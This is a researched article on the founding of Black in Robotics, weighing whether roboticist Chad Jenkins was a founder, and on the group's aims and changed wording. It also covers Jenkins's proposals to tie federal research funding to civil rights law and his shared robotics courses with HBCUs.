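# Chad Jenkins and the founding and public statements of Black in Robotics

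## Who founded Black in Robotics, and what part Jenkins played

Black in Robotics (BiR) is an American non-profit that a group of Black roboticists formed in the summer of 2020 to build community, advocate for inclusion and encourage accountability in their field. Accounts of its founding credit Ayanna Howard, Monroe Kennedy III, Maynard Holliday and Carlotta Berry. They do not credit Odest Chadwicke "Chad" Jenkins, a University of Michigan roboticist whom people sometimes link to the founding. Jenkins was prominent in that summer's public arguments about race and technology, and he is credited as a founder of a separate group, Black in Computing, whose open letter to the computing profession came out in June 2020.

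Jenkins studies robot learning from demonstration, in which a robot learns a skill from examples of a person performing it. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Jenkins, 2024) records a doctorate from the University of Southern California in 2003, eleven years on the faculty of Brown University and a move to Michigan in September 2015. By the summer of 2020 he was also associate director for undergraduate education at Michigan's Robotics Institute.

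He had worked to widen entry to the field long before that. From 2007 to 2010 he was principal investigator for Brown's $90,000 share of a collaborative National Science Foundation grant for ARTSI (Advancing Robotics Technology for Societal Impact), an alliance under the foundation's program for broadening participation in computing. He gave a tutorial on regression at the alliance's faculty workshop in Atlanta in 2009. In 2012 he spoke about his path from video games to robots at its student conference at Norfolk State University, a historically Black university in Virginia.

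### The summer of 2020

Robotics still had few Black researchers in 2020. Berry, who teaches electrical and computer engineering at Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology in Indiana, put the Black share of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) faculty at 2.4% in the institute's *Carlotta Berry Sets Example for Black People in STEM Academy*. Howard, who then chaired the School of Interactive Computing at Georgia Tech, told The Robot Report, a trade publication, that a minority student might be one of two or three people in a class "who look like you". She said a roboticist in industry might find the same at work.

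Berreby (2020), in the New York Times article *Can we make our robots less biased than we are?*, describes slights that Howard and Jenkins experienced. Howard once walked into a room to lead a meeting about navigation for a Mars rover and was told she had the wrong room, because the secretaries were working down the hall. Jenkins told Berreby that the question he hears most often on campus is whether he is on the football team.

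Minneapolis police killed George Floyd, a Black man, in late May 2020, and protests spread across the United States. In *Exploring human-robot interaction and bringing people together through robotics*, Berry (2021) discusses his death alongside the killings of Breonna Taylor and Ahmaud Arbery and the racial profiling of Christian Cooper, a birdwatcher in New York's Central Park. She also mentions the Twitter hashtag #BlackInTheIvory, which Black academics used to describe their working lives. The "Black in X" movement emerged in those weeks, made up of groups that are named after their fields and use social media to amplify one another. It had 83 member organisations a year later. In June 2020, Berry and two colleagues, Monica Cox and Tahira Reid Smith, called a meeting of Black faculty that grew into Black in Engineering. Berry also helped create Black in Robotics.

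### From a webinar to a first meeting

The fullest account from participants is in *We Are Roboticists*, a profile that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published when the group was about two years old. In it, Howard recalled declining an invitation to join the panel of a webinar about robotics and racism that the robotics community was organising. One of the panellists later told her about the conversation, and she learned that younger roboticists still faced elitism, everyday slights, lack of access and a general sense of not belonging. "I thought we were over this," said Howard, who had worked in the field for more than twenty years. She decided that a senior figure ought to take part after all, and she attended the inaugural meeting of Black in Robotics.

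Howard does not name the webinar, but one event fits her description closely. In June 2020 the non-profit Silicon Valley Robotics held an online panel on racism and robotics, moderated by its managing director, Andra Keay. Robohub's *Conversation on racism and robotics* (2020) lists the speakers as Jenkins, Kennedy, Holliday, Jasmine Lawrence, Tom Williams and Ken Goldberg. In his notes for the discussion, Jenkins writes that a Supreme Court ruling on employment discrimination came "yesterday". The Court ruled on 15 June, which puts the panel on Tuesday 16 June. A later update to Keay's write-up announced that Black in Robotics had launched on Twitter and had a website.

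If this was the webinar that Howard turned down, two of the four credited founders shared a panel with Jenkins shortly before the group took shape, and he contributed to the conversation that changed Howard's mind. The identification rests on topic, timing and the list of speakers; neither Howard nor Keay draws the connection. A complaint made that evening suggests why a new organisation might have appealed to people. VentureBeat's *Black roboticists on racism, bias, and building better AI* reports that Lawrence, a product manager on a robotics project at Alphabet, saw no progress in making space "for us to congregate as minorities". She also feared alienating her co-workers if she pressed the matter herself.

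The date of the first meeting is less certain than that of the panel. The organisation was running by 16 September 2020, when Crowe (2020), in *Black in Robotics' Ayanna Howard, Monroe Kennedy on diversity and inclusion*, described Howard and Kennedy as academic co-leads of "a new organization". If the reading above is right, the founders first met in the three months between the panel and that article.

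Howard talks about newcomers who feel that they do not belong, while Berry's account of the founding is about how the technology is used. She told ASME that other groups for Black engineers already existed, but that the small circle of Black roboticists hoped to "speak with one voice" on the uses of what they built. Her example was biased artificial intelligence in criminal justice, and her point was that the people who invent a system should be able to show that they care what others do with it. Earlier, a year after the founding, she had described the aim as having a say in the design of AI systems, so that they would not carry a systemic bias against people of colour. The two motives are compatible, and a group of this size could easily have started with both.

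### Who gets the credit

The sources use "founder" loosely. In one article on the group's first regional chapter, in Boston, The Robot Report calls Howard a "co-founder" and Kennedy a "founding member" without explaining the difference. By Howard's own account, she joined a conversation that others had begun. Still, the article is better evidence than most of what came later, because it appeared within months of the founding and its writer had spoken to Howard.

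Stanford Robotics Center's *Monroe Kennedy champions diversity and humanity in Robotics at ICRA 2025* quotes an article that calls Kennedy, a mechanical engineer at Stanford University, co-founder of "Black & Robotics", evidently a slip for Black in Robotics. Silicon Valley Robotics also lists both Howard and Kennedy on a steering committee for the group's allies (supporters who join its work without being Black roboticists). That committee was separate from the founders, but Howard and Kennedy's membership is consistent with their having run the organisation from early on.

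Holliday is an engineer who has worked on defence technology in and out of government. Johnson's WIRED article *How to Stop Robots From Becoming Racist* (2022) reports that Holliday helped found the non-profit in 2020, and his biography on the Black in Robotics directors' page also credits him with helping to found it. Such biographies usually come from their subjects, but this one is on the organisation's own site, where his fellow directors could object to it. The sources for Berry are the ASME profile, for which she gave an interview, and a fellowship biography from the Open Source Hardware Association (OSHWA), *Open Hardware Creators in Academia Fellow*. According to the biography, she co-founded both Black in Robotics and Black in Engineering during a sabbatical.

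None of these sources gives a complete list of founders. The four names come from separate credits, mostly in pieces that each cover one person, so they may not include every founder. Jenkins's absence from the four is not enough to show that he wasn't a founder, so whether he was one needs to be checked separately.

### The evidence on Jenkins

The most useful evidence dates from the founding year, and the best of it is Berreby's New York Times article, which Georgia Tech dates to 22 November 2020. Berreby opens with a police robot that killed a gunman in Dallas in 2016, the first such killing in the United States, then asks what robotics researchers were prepared to do about bias in their machines and their profession. He interviewed Howard and Jenkins, and calls Howard "a leader of the organization Black in Robotics". He describes Jenkins as one of the lead organisers and writers of the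 Black in Computing statement, but doesn't mention him having a role in Black in Robotics.

Berreby also reports that Howard, the leader of Black in Robotics, had not signed the founding document of Black in Computing, which is further evidence that the two organisations were separate. She and Jenkins held similar views on policy. Neither signed "No Justice, No Robots", a pledge by 104 researchers to keep robots and robot research away from law enforcement. Jenkins thought it worth considering but held that "the bigger issue" was who is in the room, from the research lab to the executive board. Howard objected that if people with ethical values refuse to work with the police, others will say yes. Berreby never suggests that the two spoke for one organisation, though a reader could get that impression.

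Another account, the Computing Research Association's *CCC Council Member Chad Jenkins in NYT Article* (2021), credits Jenkins with contributions to the text. The post is about racial bias in robots and what researchers were doing about it. It covers his work on the Black in Computing letter but does not mention Black in Robotics, which was then a few months old. A founder would have had an obvious reason to mention it.

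Jenkins's clearest founding credit is in the author note on VentureBeat's *Chad Jenkins* page, which calls him "a cofounder of BlackInComputing.org". The note lists him as an associate professor, a rank he held only until September 2020, and his CV dates his VentureBeat opinion column to August of that year. The wording therefore probably dates from the weeks when Black in Robotics was forming, and authors normally supply such notes themselves. *Reflections on Black in Computing*, which Jenkins coauthored in Communications of the ACM, also supports the credit, stating that its coauthors initiated the June 2020 letter.

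Only one account mentions Jenkins in connection with the founding of Black in Robotics. It comes from Yves Nazon II, who was a doctoral candidate in mechanical engineering at Michigan in 2020. He told ASME that he and other Black students were unhappy with the administration's response to the killings of that spring. He wanted to take part in the movement on campus and find other Black roboticists who could help him think about his future, so he asked Jenkins, his mentor, for advice. Jenkins urged him to look into Black in Robotics, which the ASME profile describes as "in the organizational stage" at the time. Nazon went to the first meeting and later became student co-lead on the national board.

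So Jenkins knew about the group before it had properly begun and thought well enough of it to send a student. It would be unsurprising that he knew if Kennedy and Holliday had just appeared on a panel with him. Nazon does not say whether Jenkins attended the meeting or helped to plan it. Nazon was also recalling events from about two years earlier, so he may have their order slightly wrong. But the profile describes the founding through three board members and presents Jenkins only as Nazon's mentor. If Jenkins had been a co-founder, it would be strange for both Nazon and the writer to leave that out.

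Black in Robotics lists seven national directors on its own page: Howard, Kennedy, Holliday, Berry, Edward Tunstel, De'Aira Bryant and Monica Anderson-Herzog. Jenkins's absence shows that he does not help to run the organisation now, but it is weaker evidence about who founded it, because founders are not always directors and people leave boards. Nazon, student co-lead at the time of the ASME profile, is no longer on the list either. The page has also not been updated consistently, with Howard listed as a dean at Ohio State University in one place and still as a chair at Georgia Tech in another. A team page from 2020 or the papers of incorporation would be far better evidence about who started the organisation.

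Much the same caution applies to his CV. The forty-page document, dated November 2024, lists no role in Black in Robotics, but that doesn't rule one out. It also omits the June 2020 panel, at which Jenkins certainly spoke, and his co-founding of Black in Computing, which is almost certain. Without those gaps, the omission would be stronger evidence that he had no role, because he lists other founding credits, including founder of the Humanity-Centered Robotics Initiative at Brown and founding program chair of an early-career award.

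*Chad Jenkins receives Harold R. Johnson Diversity Service Award*, from his employer, the University of Michigan, also mentions no founding role in Black in Robotics. It describes his work for equity in some detail, including a student group for people of colour in computer science that he advised from its founding and the groups of students he took to a conference on diversity in computing. A founding role in a national robotics group would have belonged there, but the article does not mention Black in Computing either.

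Event biographies also credit Jenkins with other founding roles. Tapia Conference's *Chad Jenkins*, written for an award in 2024, describes him as founding chair of Michigan's robotics major and says he helped create the Skip Ellis Early Career Award, which honours the first Black American to earn a doctorate in computer science. Robohub's *Chad Jenkins talk that ain't right AI mistakes and Black lives*, an announcement of a talk by Jenkins in March 2021, links his ideas to the BlackInComputing.org letter. These texts are short, and their subjects usually supply the facts. They are decent evidence for what they include, but an omission is poor evidence that something didn't happen.

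It is unclear how Jenkins came to be linked to the founding, but there are several possible sources of confusion. Michigan's award notice describes the New York Times piece as a profile he shared with "other Black leaders in AI and robotics", a phrase that a hurried reader could mistake for the name of an organisation. An abridged reprint in the Star Tribune added to the confusion by keeping the passage on Jenkins as lead organiser of a manifesto but cutting both the name of the group behind it and the words that identified Howard as a leader of Black in Robotics. Jenkins has since joined the board of Black in AI, a third organisation whose name differs from the others by one word.

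## What Black in Robotics asks of the robotics community

The founders gave two motives for starting Black in Robotics: newcomers felt alone in the field, and Black roboticists wanted a say in how people use what they build. Both are present in the mission statement on the home page of Black in Robotics, which has four aims:

- to bring together researchers, industry professionals and students who want a more inclusive field and will help one another through academic, corporate and entrepreneurial careers;
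- to argue for "more inclusion of diverse intellectual voices" in the organisations where members live and work;
- to secure "a seat at the table" during the development, testing and deployment of robots "that affect our communities";
- to amplify members' collective voices in calls for social justice.

The seat at the table is the most demanding of these aims because, unlike mentoring a student, it requires someone else's permission. A manufacturer, or a buyer such as a hospital or a police force, has to let people in before it settles the design. The mission statement doesn't specify who would take the seat or whether that person could stop a project. "Our communities" presumably means Black communities, although the word "Black" appears in none of the four aims. The call for social justice doesn't mention any particular law or reform.

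The leaders are more specific in interviews, but there they speak for themselves rather than for Black in Robotics. The organisation's chapter guidelines require local groups to get a national committee's approval for any official public statement beyond publicity for their activities.

### The three pillars

The three pillars of Black in Robotics' work are community, advocacy and accountability. To build community, it supports networking and mentoring through events and social media. Here it mostly asks individuals for their time, especially experienced roboticists who can advise younger ones. For advocacy, it gathers job openings, connects employers and universities with candidates, and publicises members' research. It wants employers to send it their vacancies and other researchers to use work they might otherwise miss.

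On accountability, Black in Robotics says that progress needs tracking, and it offers to help universities and companies find and keep talent and publicise their successes. It also offers training for their teams, and it has issued four annual impact reports of its own. Its description of the accountability pillar includes no hiring target, deadline or penalty. VentureBeat reports that Holliday, one of the credited founders, had gone much further at the June 2020 panel on racism and robotics, calling for companies to tie executives' pay to diversity measures and for boards to answer for poor progress.

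Black in Robotics makes its firmest request of the companies that sponsor it. *BiR Tiered Sponsors* asks each company for a public plan to support workforce inclusion, with a strong draft in place before the company picks a sponsorship level. Outsiders could then compare the plan with the company's later hiring. But the organisation states no rules on what a plan must contain or what happens if a sponsor ignores it. A small group that relies on companies for money and jobs may not be able to insist.

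### Goals for allies

Black in Robotics' *Latest News* still invites people who "do not identify as Black" to join as allies. The allies' steering committee makes the most practical requests, in a list published by Silicon Valley Robotics. Keay and Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-chair the committee, which set four goals.

Toward the financial goal, allies can introduce potential sponsors or help write grant applications. Academics can recommend members for panels, jobs and awards, cite their papers, and add their work to reading lists and courses. The committee also encourages academics to collaborate with robotics faculty at historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs) and other minority-serving institutions. People in companies can arrange internships, give talks to early-career members, or mentor them. The last goal, general support, includes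 speaking up for underrepresented colleagues at work and helping with workshops for schoolchildren.

Most of this requires little sacrifice from an ally. The exception is a suggestion that allies join a panel only if the event is diverse. A researcher who set that condition could lose the invitation, but an organiser who wanted that researcher enough would have a reason to look harder for a diverse group of speakers. Black in Robotics keeps a speakers bureau and a publication list, so the organiser could not easily claim that there was nobody to invite.

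Some requests were for a single project. Black in Robotics' *Partnering with the Pan-African Robotics Competition in 2021* sought people who had mentored or organised competitions and could advise entrants online, around their own schedules. It also asked sponsors for money and prizes such as small robotics kits.

The list also responds to a complaint by several speakers on the June 2020 panel that diversity work should not fall disproportionately on Black employees. According to ASME, Howard likewise believes the burden belongs with companies that have no diversity. She said about one company a month was contacting Black in Robotics to ask what it could do. Allies and sponsors can take on only some of the work. The sponsorship program itself needs people to manage payments, maintain a book of members' résumés and run mentoring, and the organisation expects to rely at least partly on volunteers.

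### The case for representation

Black students are underrepresented in engineering. Wessling (2024), in *Black History Month*, an article for The Robot Report, reports that 12.7% of Americans identified as Black in 2018, while Black students earned 4.2% of engineering bachelor's degrees, 4.8% of master's degrees and 4.2% of doctorates. Kenechukwu Mbanisi, a member of Black in Robotics who teaches at Olin College in Massachusetts, told Wessling that being the only Black student in a class "sends a message" that the student may not fit. If such students give up, the next cohort has fewer Black professors to look to, which Mbanisi called "a chicken-and-egg problem".

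The scarcity of Black roboticists is well documented, but there is less evidence that isolation drives them out. In *A call for diversity, equity, and inclusion in robotics*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, Yashinski (2024) notes that there is very little diversity data on robotics and assumes that figures for science and engineering overall apply. Her evidence on why people leave is mostly about other groups. For example, women earn more than half of STEM degrees but hold 15% of tenured and tenure-track posts, and many who leave academia blame a toxic workplace. The degree figures also suggest that much of the loss happens before people get robotics jobs, which supports holding workshops in schools more than networking among professionals.

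Mentors do not have to be Black, either. Kennedy told the June 2020 panel that he became a professor because his graduate advisers, neither of them Black, said he was good enough. Berry advises young people to find several mentors, not necessarily of their own race, gender or discipline. Mbanisi accepts that people can thrive without role models but says having them makes it easier for more people to do so.

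Berry also wants Black professors because of their effect on white students. She told ASME that those who have seen a Black woman in authority will not need to question a Black colleague's competence later, or wonder whether she got the job because of affirmative action. This answers people who suspect that diversity programs lower standards, though Berry bases it on her experience as a teacher, not on a study of how her students' attitudes change.

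The argument about biased machines starts from the well-supported claim that systems often work badly for people missing from the data and the tests. Facial recognition is the usual example. Berreby notes, in the article reprinted in the Star Tribune, that such systems identify white faces more accurately than others. Howard has tested facial-recognition and language software and found unequal outcomes. Michelle Johnson, who directs a rehabilitation robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, gave a subtler example in a January 2021 discussion, transcribed in Robohub's *Robots4Humanity in next Society, Robots and Us* (2021). She described a paper that recommended giving social robots eyes with a pupil. Most of the people in its survey were white, with eyes in which the pupil stands out, and she doubted that people with darker eyes would care whether a robot's eyes had one.

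It doesn't follow that a more diverse team would have caught the mistake, though the leaders largely assume it would. Berry wants designers to ask whether a robot will recognise brown and black skin, female voices and unfamiliar accents, but any team can ask those questions once they are on a checklist. She proposes using richer data and having students test their designs on people in their dormitories. Both would help a team of any make-up, provided the dormitories are reasonably mixed. Howard is looking for algorithms that correct unequal outputs or help train developers.

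Holliday's answer is in a 2017 report for the research institute RAND, to which he contributed, as Johnson reported in WIRED. The report warned that technical methods alone cannot resolve bias in machine learning and that organisations also need to hire diverse teams. One reason to agree is that a checklist covers only the failures somebody has already thought of. *Not Only WEIRD but “Uncanny”?*, a review of diversity in research on human-robot interaction, describes a Black police officer whose standard helmet had no room for an afro. A designer who had never had an afro could easily have overlooked that problem.

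Still, Berry and Mbanisi probably overstate the point in describing a team with identical backgrounds as full of blind spots. *“Antisocial Today and Also Always”?*, an interview study of robotics engineering students, found that many of them challenged the stereotype of the engineer who ignores social questions. It concluded that claims about engineers' biases and blind spots need to be specific to their context. Being Black doesn't make a designer unbiased either, as Lawrence said of herself on the June 2020 panel. The more modest claim that a mixed team has more chances to notice a problem still stands.

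Giving Black engineers a seat at the table still leaves out people who aren't engineers. Alka Roy, founder of the Responsible Innovation Project, said in the January 2021 discussion that community voices had been missing at the innovation centre where she used to work. When a city took part, it usually sent its chief technology officer. Roy also doubted the idea of "inclusive" robots, because she thinks some things should be excluded. Ariel Anders, a roboticist on the board of Women in Robotics, defended the principle of "nothing about us without us" and concluded that people from all backgrounds need to build robots, but admitted that she didn't know how to make that happen.

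Howard told ASME that roboticists have "solved the easy problems" and that the really hard ones need people with "lived experience" to be part of the solution. She gave no example, but *Accelerating the pace of innovation in robotics by fostering diversity* (Macari, Fratzl and colleagues, 2024) gives some from interviews with ten research leaders. Allison Okamura of Stanford said that knitting, a student's hobby, had become a way of making soft robots in her laboratory. Kennedy said that his students' backgrounds and interests had led to work he would not otherwise have done. Neither is neutral, since Kennedy helps run Black in Robotics and Okamura sits on its allies' committee.

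Macari and colleagues also cite an analysis of 9 million papers that found a strong correlation between a team's ethnic diversity and its citations, and that used statistical matching to argue that diversity was one of the causes. Their own study covers 25 years of robotics papers and looks only at gender. Among papers with five or more authors, those with at least a quarter women averaged more citations in every year from 2007 to 2020. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, and it is no evidence about race in robotics. Citations also measure the attention of other researchers, not whether a robot works for Black users. Macari and colleagues add that hiring a mixed team is not enough, because its members must feel safe and valued before they will speak up. This fits Black in Robotics' emphasis on community.

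To companies that care mainly about profit, Berry argues that a diverse workforce helps create a better and more accessible product. Mbanisi gives the example of Zipline, whose drones deliver medical supplies in some African countries. He says the company had to work closely with partners there, but that is as much a reason to consult local people as to hire them.

Black in Robotics would be justified even without these benefits. It says it was formed to address "systemic inequities" in the field. If Black students face barriers that others don't, those barriers are unfair whether or not removing them leads to better robots.

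### The change of wording

Robohub's profile *Black In Robotics*, which introduces the group as "a new organization", contains an early self-description. Much of that description matches the current page word for word, so the differences are easy to see.

| Subject | Early wording | Current wording |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | "Black Roboticists, Allies, and Organizational Sponsors" | "Roboticists, Advocates, and Organizational Sponsors" |
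| Goal | "enhancing diversity, inclusion and equity in robotics" | "enhancing inclusivity in robotics" |
| Desired result | "increased presence of black and under-represented minorities" | "the excellence of All, including Black and under-represented minorities" |
| Progress to highlight | "increased diversity" | "maintaining intellectual diversity" |

The loss of "increased presence" matters most because anyone with employment figures could check whether a company had more Black roboticists than before. "Maintaining intellectual diversity" is much harder to check and need not refer to race. *Science Needs Diversity, Robotics Needs Diversity* (Guo, 2025), an editorial in IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine, begins its case for diversity with the field's need for biologists and materials scientists as well as engineers, and a team could include all of these without having any Black members.

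The new names for participants are also no longer based on race, since anyone can be an advocate. Membership is now open to all. The three pillars, the reference to systemic inequities and the organisation's name have not changed, and the current page still has an "Ally Engagement" heading.

The versions are undated, so the timing of the changes is uncertain. *Amazon Robotics is primary sponsor of new Black in Robotics Boston chapter*, published by Amazon Science in autumn 2020, uses the older "diversity, inclusion, and equity". An undated list of groups, *more affinity groups*, reproduces a version that calls the group a non-profit rather than a "new organization" but still describes it as made up of "Black Roboticists, Allies". The organisation therefore probably revised the text in at least two stages. Black in Robotics was still inviting people to become "members and allies" in its notice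 for a May 2022 social hour at ICRA, one of the two largest robotics conferences. *Black in Robotics* (Kennedy and Howard, 2024), published in Science Robotics that December, has "equity" in its subtitle. The leaders had not dropped the word by then, though a journal article is weak evidence of when a website changed.

Black in Robotics gives no reason for the new wording on the page. Diversity programs in the United States came under growing pressure during the organisation's first five years. The Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions in June 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump signed orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programs in the federal government and among its contractors. Because the revision is also undated, there is no good evidence that either event caused it.

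## What Jenkins argued in his own name

In the summer of 2020, Jenkins argued that the government should withhold research money from laboratories and university departments that fail to include Black students. He spoke as a computer scientist and an organiser of Black in Computing, not on behalf of Black in Robotics, which asks companies and researchers for help with no penalty for refusing.

### The Black in Computing letter

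His first statement that summer was a collective one, Black in Computing's *An Open Letter & Call to Action to the Computing Community* (2020), which came out on 8 June, two weeks after George Floyd's death. Its five initiators, Quincy Brown, Jamika Burge, Tyrone Grandison, Jenkins and Tawanna Dillahunt, are listed first among the signatories.

The signers begin with Floyd and other Black people who were killed, then turn to their own workplaces. They describe police, students and faculty harassing Black students in computer labs where they supposedly didn't "belong", and people offering Black academics directions in their own departments. They say a department's only Black professor ends up doing its diversity work and loses time for research. They also argue that computing is not neutral, citing machine learning systems that label Black people as animals or criminals, and algorithms that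 carry segregation into housing, lending, admissions and hiring.

Their three main requests are for places of work and study free of racism, a commitment to tackle the institutional racism that pushes Black people out of computing, and a culture that protects the health of all students. They also ask organisations that receive public money to comply with existing civil rights laws, and communities to set up bodies to collect data and certify that outcomes are fair. According to the Star Tribune, a linked list of actions included spending at least 13% of an organisation's funds with Black-owned businesses and tying promotions to measures of racial equity.

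By November 2020 nearly 200 Black scientists and more than 400 allies had signed. Monica Anderson-Herzog, now a director of Black in Robotics, and Yves Nazon, the student Jenkins sent to its first meeting, signed as Black members of the computing community. Carlotta Berry signed as an ally, presumably because she is an engineer outside computing. Kennedy and Holliday, like Howard, are not on the list. Their absence doesn't necessarily mean they disagreed, since according to a note at the end, some people who shared the concerns feared repercussions if they signed.

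The Computing Research Association soon promoted the letter to its members in *Amplifying Resources for Inclusiveness in Computing*, and AccessComputing, a project that works to widen participation in the field, endorsed it. The letter had more than 700 signatures by April 2021, but in their follow-up that month in Communications of the ACM, the five initiators saw "little real action beyond initial statements". They repeated the request about civil rights law and added that publicly funded organisations must go beyond compliance and show results.

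### Civil rights law as a condition of grants

Jenkins expanded on that request in Michigan Engineering's *Technology that serves all*, an interview from June 2020. His one proposal was that the government apply existing civil rights laws to its funding of science and computing. His main example was Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programs that receive federal money. He took it to require fair results as well as an absence of open discrimination.

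The step is meant to give professors a career reason to mentor students. Grants bring professors prestige and pay for the graduate students who become the next generation of faculty. Helping a student who is falling behind does neither, so most professors put funding first, Jenkins said, and those who don't "take a hit to their career". If every grant application had to show how the applicant included students in the classroom and the laboratory, mentoring would help professors win grants. More of them would then do it, and minority faculty would do a smaller share.

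Jenkins gave economic reasons for the change. Black students made up only 2% or 3% of computer science and engineering majors at Michigan, by his estimate, while computer science graduates earned about $30,000 more than those from any other engineering major. He also worried about robotics in particular. He said the American economy had grown on the exploited labour of Black people, and the country was now building an automated labour force that might again leave them out of the benefits.

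Jenkins's argument about the 2016 election is much weaker. He blamed the result on a lack of diversity in computing. He thought that if more women and minorities had been involved, somebody would have told Facebook that its dealings with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained users' data, were wrong. That may be true, but Facebook would also have had to listen, and it had commercial reasons not to.

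### The $100 billion

By August, Jenkins was responding to the Endless Frontier Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that proposed investing $100 billion in the National Science Foundation, as AEI's *Metascience, R&D, and Federal Research Spending* recounts. In a VentureBeat opinion column, *Before we put $100 billion into AI*, he complained that the bills before Congress promised ethics, fairness and transparency without defining those terms precisely. He preferred "equal opportunity", a term with a clearer meaning and the civil rights movement behind it.

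The column's premise is that research money pays for people as well as technology. Publicly funded laboratories train the engineers whom companies hire and the academics who will teach later engineers. A laboratory that leaves out Black students therefore affects who builds commercial AI years later. Jenkins named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Clearview and Amazon as companies whose development and executive teams were far from diverse. He connected that lack of diversity with the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested in January 2020 because of an AI system's mistake. In his view, the government can change the industry by choosing which laboratories to fund, much as a venture capitalist chooses companies, but with the public interest as its goal.

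Jenkins proposed refusing money to computer science departments that had graduated only a token number of Black students, and to researchers who had received millions in public funds without ever successfully mentoring a Black student. He also proposed rewarding researchers who combined good science with the inclusion of Black scholars.

Ideally, the funding agencies would apply the tests, but Jenkins doubted that they could do it well because the scientists who review grants come from the system under review. He likened this to "the police policing the police". He raised the possibility of an independent agency responsible for equal opportunity across all federal research, so that enforcement would not be divided among bodies solely within the executive branch. He acknowledged that he is neither a lawyer nor a civil servant, and recalled his pride at winning federal grants and at shaking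 President George W. Bush's hand in 2007.

Jenkins called the fix easy on paper and hard in practice. As EPIC's *Schumer Bill Would Dramatically Increase AI Funding* describes it, the next version of the bill fell far short of what he wanted. It would have increased the foundation's budget partly to improve the diversity of the science and engineering workforce, but a goal for new spending is much weaker than a rule that makes departments ineligible.

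### Small numbers and the law

A professor can choose students fairly and still fail Jenkins's test for individuals. If a professor picked ten doctoral students at random from a pool that was 4.2% Black, the share among engineering doctorates, there would be roughly a 65% chance that none of them was Black. Cutting off the professor's grants would punish them for bad luck. The test would also give professors a reason to choose students by race, which is unlawful after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on university admissions. And laboratories could pass the test by competing for the same few students, without increasing the number of Black roboticists.

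Jenkins can partly answer the objection about the size of the pool. His test counts mentoring, so it could include undergraduates and summer interns, and a researcher who has spent millions in public money has had many chances to take one on. When his Michigan interviewer asked whether the answer was that simple, he said yes, because many professors already do this work and know how. He would presumably add that laboratories have little reason to enlarge the pool if they can all blame its size.

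The objection is much weaker against his test for departments. In a class of a hundred graduates drawn from the same pool, the chance of having no Black students is only about 1%, so a department that has graduated almost none for years should explain why. It would be fairer to threaten departments with ineligibility and ask individual professors for the account he proposed in June of how they include students.

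The law is a harder problem because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that Title VI itself forbids only intentional discrimination. Federal agencies had regulations that also covered unequal results, so the power Jenkins wanted them to use already existed. But the Justice Department repealed its version in December 2025, and a rule based on outcomes would now probably need new legislation.

Officials with quite different aims can also withhold grants. In March 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about $400 million in grants and contracts with Columbia University over its handling of antisemitism. Jenkins suggested an independent agency. Such an agency might offer some protection against political use of this power, provided that a president could not direct it.

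### Who pays for the mistakes

In March 2021 Jenkins gave an online talk called "That Ain't Right: AI Mistakes and Black Lives". In the abstract, published in Robohub's *Chad Jenkins’ talk* (2021), he asks who will be harmed by the "likely mistakes and potential misuse" of AI systems. The title makes it fairly clear that his answer is Black people, and the arrest of Williams is the kind of harm he had in mind. He repeats the funding proposal as a remedy, in places word for word.

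He also proposes a technical remedy, building robots whose reasoning people can inspect. He had touched on this at the end of the VentureBeat column, where he said it would be more fun to argue that nonparametric belief propagation will beat neural networks for capable and explainable robots. With that method, a robot keeps many weighted guesses about, for example, where an object is. The spread of those guesses measures the robot's uncertainty, and an engineer can inspect it.

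Neither remedy does much for someone an AI system has already harmed. New funding rules would take years to change the make-up of a development team. Maynard Holliday of Black in Robotics came closer to answering the question with two principles from an algorithmic bill of rights, which Johnson describes. People should know when an algorithm is going to make a high-stakes decision about them, and they should be able to dispute the decision or have it reviewed. Such rights would have helped Williams more than a change in who wins grants.

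### Courses shared with HBCUs

Jenkins led the design of Michigan's undergraduate robotics major, which opened in 2022. Jenkins, Atkins and colleagues (2023) write in *The Michigan Robotics Undergraduate Curriculum* that a student's success should depend on ability and drive, not on which high school the student went to. The first course, Robotics 101, teaches linear algebra through robotics problems, before calculus, so students whose schools offered no advanced calculus don't start behind.

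Michigan shared the course from the beginning. Michigan Engineering's *Diversifying robotics with a one-of-a-kind collaborative teaching model* describes the autumn 2020 class, which Jessy Grizzle of Michigan taught jointly with Dwayne Joseph of Morehouse College, an HBCU in Atlanta. The class had 39 students at Michigan, 12 at Morehouse and one at Spelman College, another Atlanta HBCU. The students met over Zoom and learned to turn the mathematics into working programs.

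In 2021, Jenkins taught a second course, Robotics 102, with two colleagues at Berea College in Kentucky, which charges no tuition and mainly serves students from Appalachia. Berea is not an HBCU, but Howard University and the Atlanta colleges later offered the course too. Students watch the lectures in their own time and spend class time programming a small wheeled robot, the MBot. They program it first to keep a fixed distance from an object, then to follow a wall, and then to find its way through a maze. Each MBot kit costs $360, and Michigan gives the kits to its minority-serving partners.

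Jenkins calls the arrangement a Distributed Teaching Collaborative. His colleagues at these colleges teach three or four courses a semester, which leaves them little time to write a new one in a fast-moving subject. Michigan supplies materials and teaching assistants, and the partners contribute their greater classroom experience. The Toyota Research Institute supported the first two courses. Amazon and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation added support in 2022, and the foundation's award covered several universities.

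By its fourth year the program had four courses. Robotics 101 had taught 57 students from the Atlanta colleges, 76 at Howard, 52 at Florida A&M University and nearly 1,000 at Michigan. Morehouse had begun to run the linear algebra course on its own, and its students had worked as teaching assistants when Howard first offered it. At least one student has followed the path Jenkins hoped to open. Kori Kobylak took Robotics 102 at Berea and then spent a summer in Michigan's robotics department adapting the MBot for schoolchildren, according to Michigan Robotics' *College robots tweaked with Scratch inspire younger students*.

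These numbers measure access, but not how many students at the partner colleges went on to graduate school or a job in robotics, which is the program's purpose. Jenkins reported in 2022 that students at Morehouse and Berea were performing as well as those at Michigan, but he was describing his own program and gave no grades. Still, the courses meet one objection to his funding proposal because they enlarge the pool of qualified applicants without anyone selecting students by race.

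### Agreement and difference with Black in Robotics

Jenkins and Black in Robotics agree on most of the problem. Both want Black people to take part in developing robots and AI systems, and both want experienced researchers to mentor newcomers. Howard and Jenkins each object to leaving the work of inclusion to the few Black people already present.

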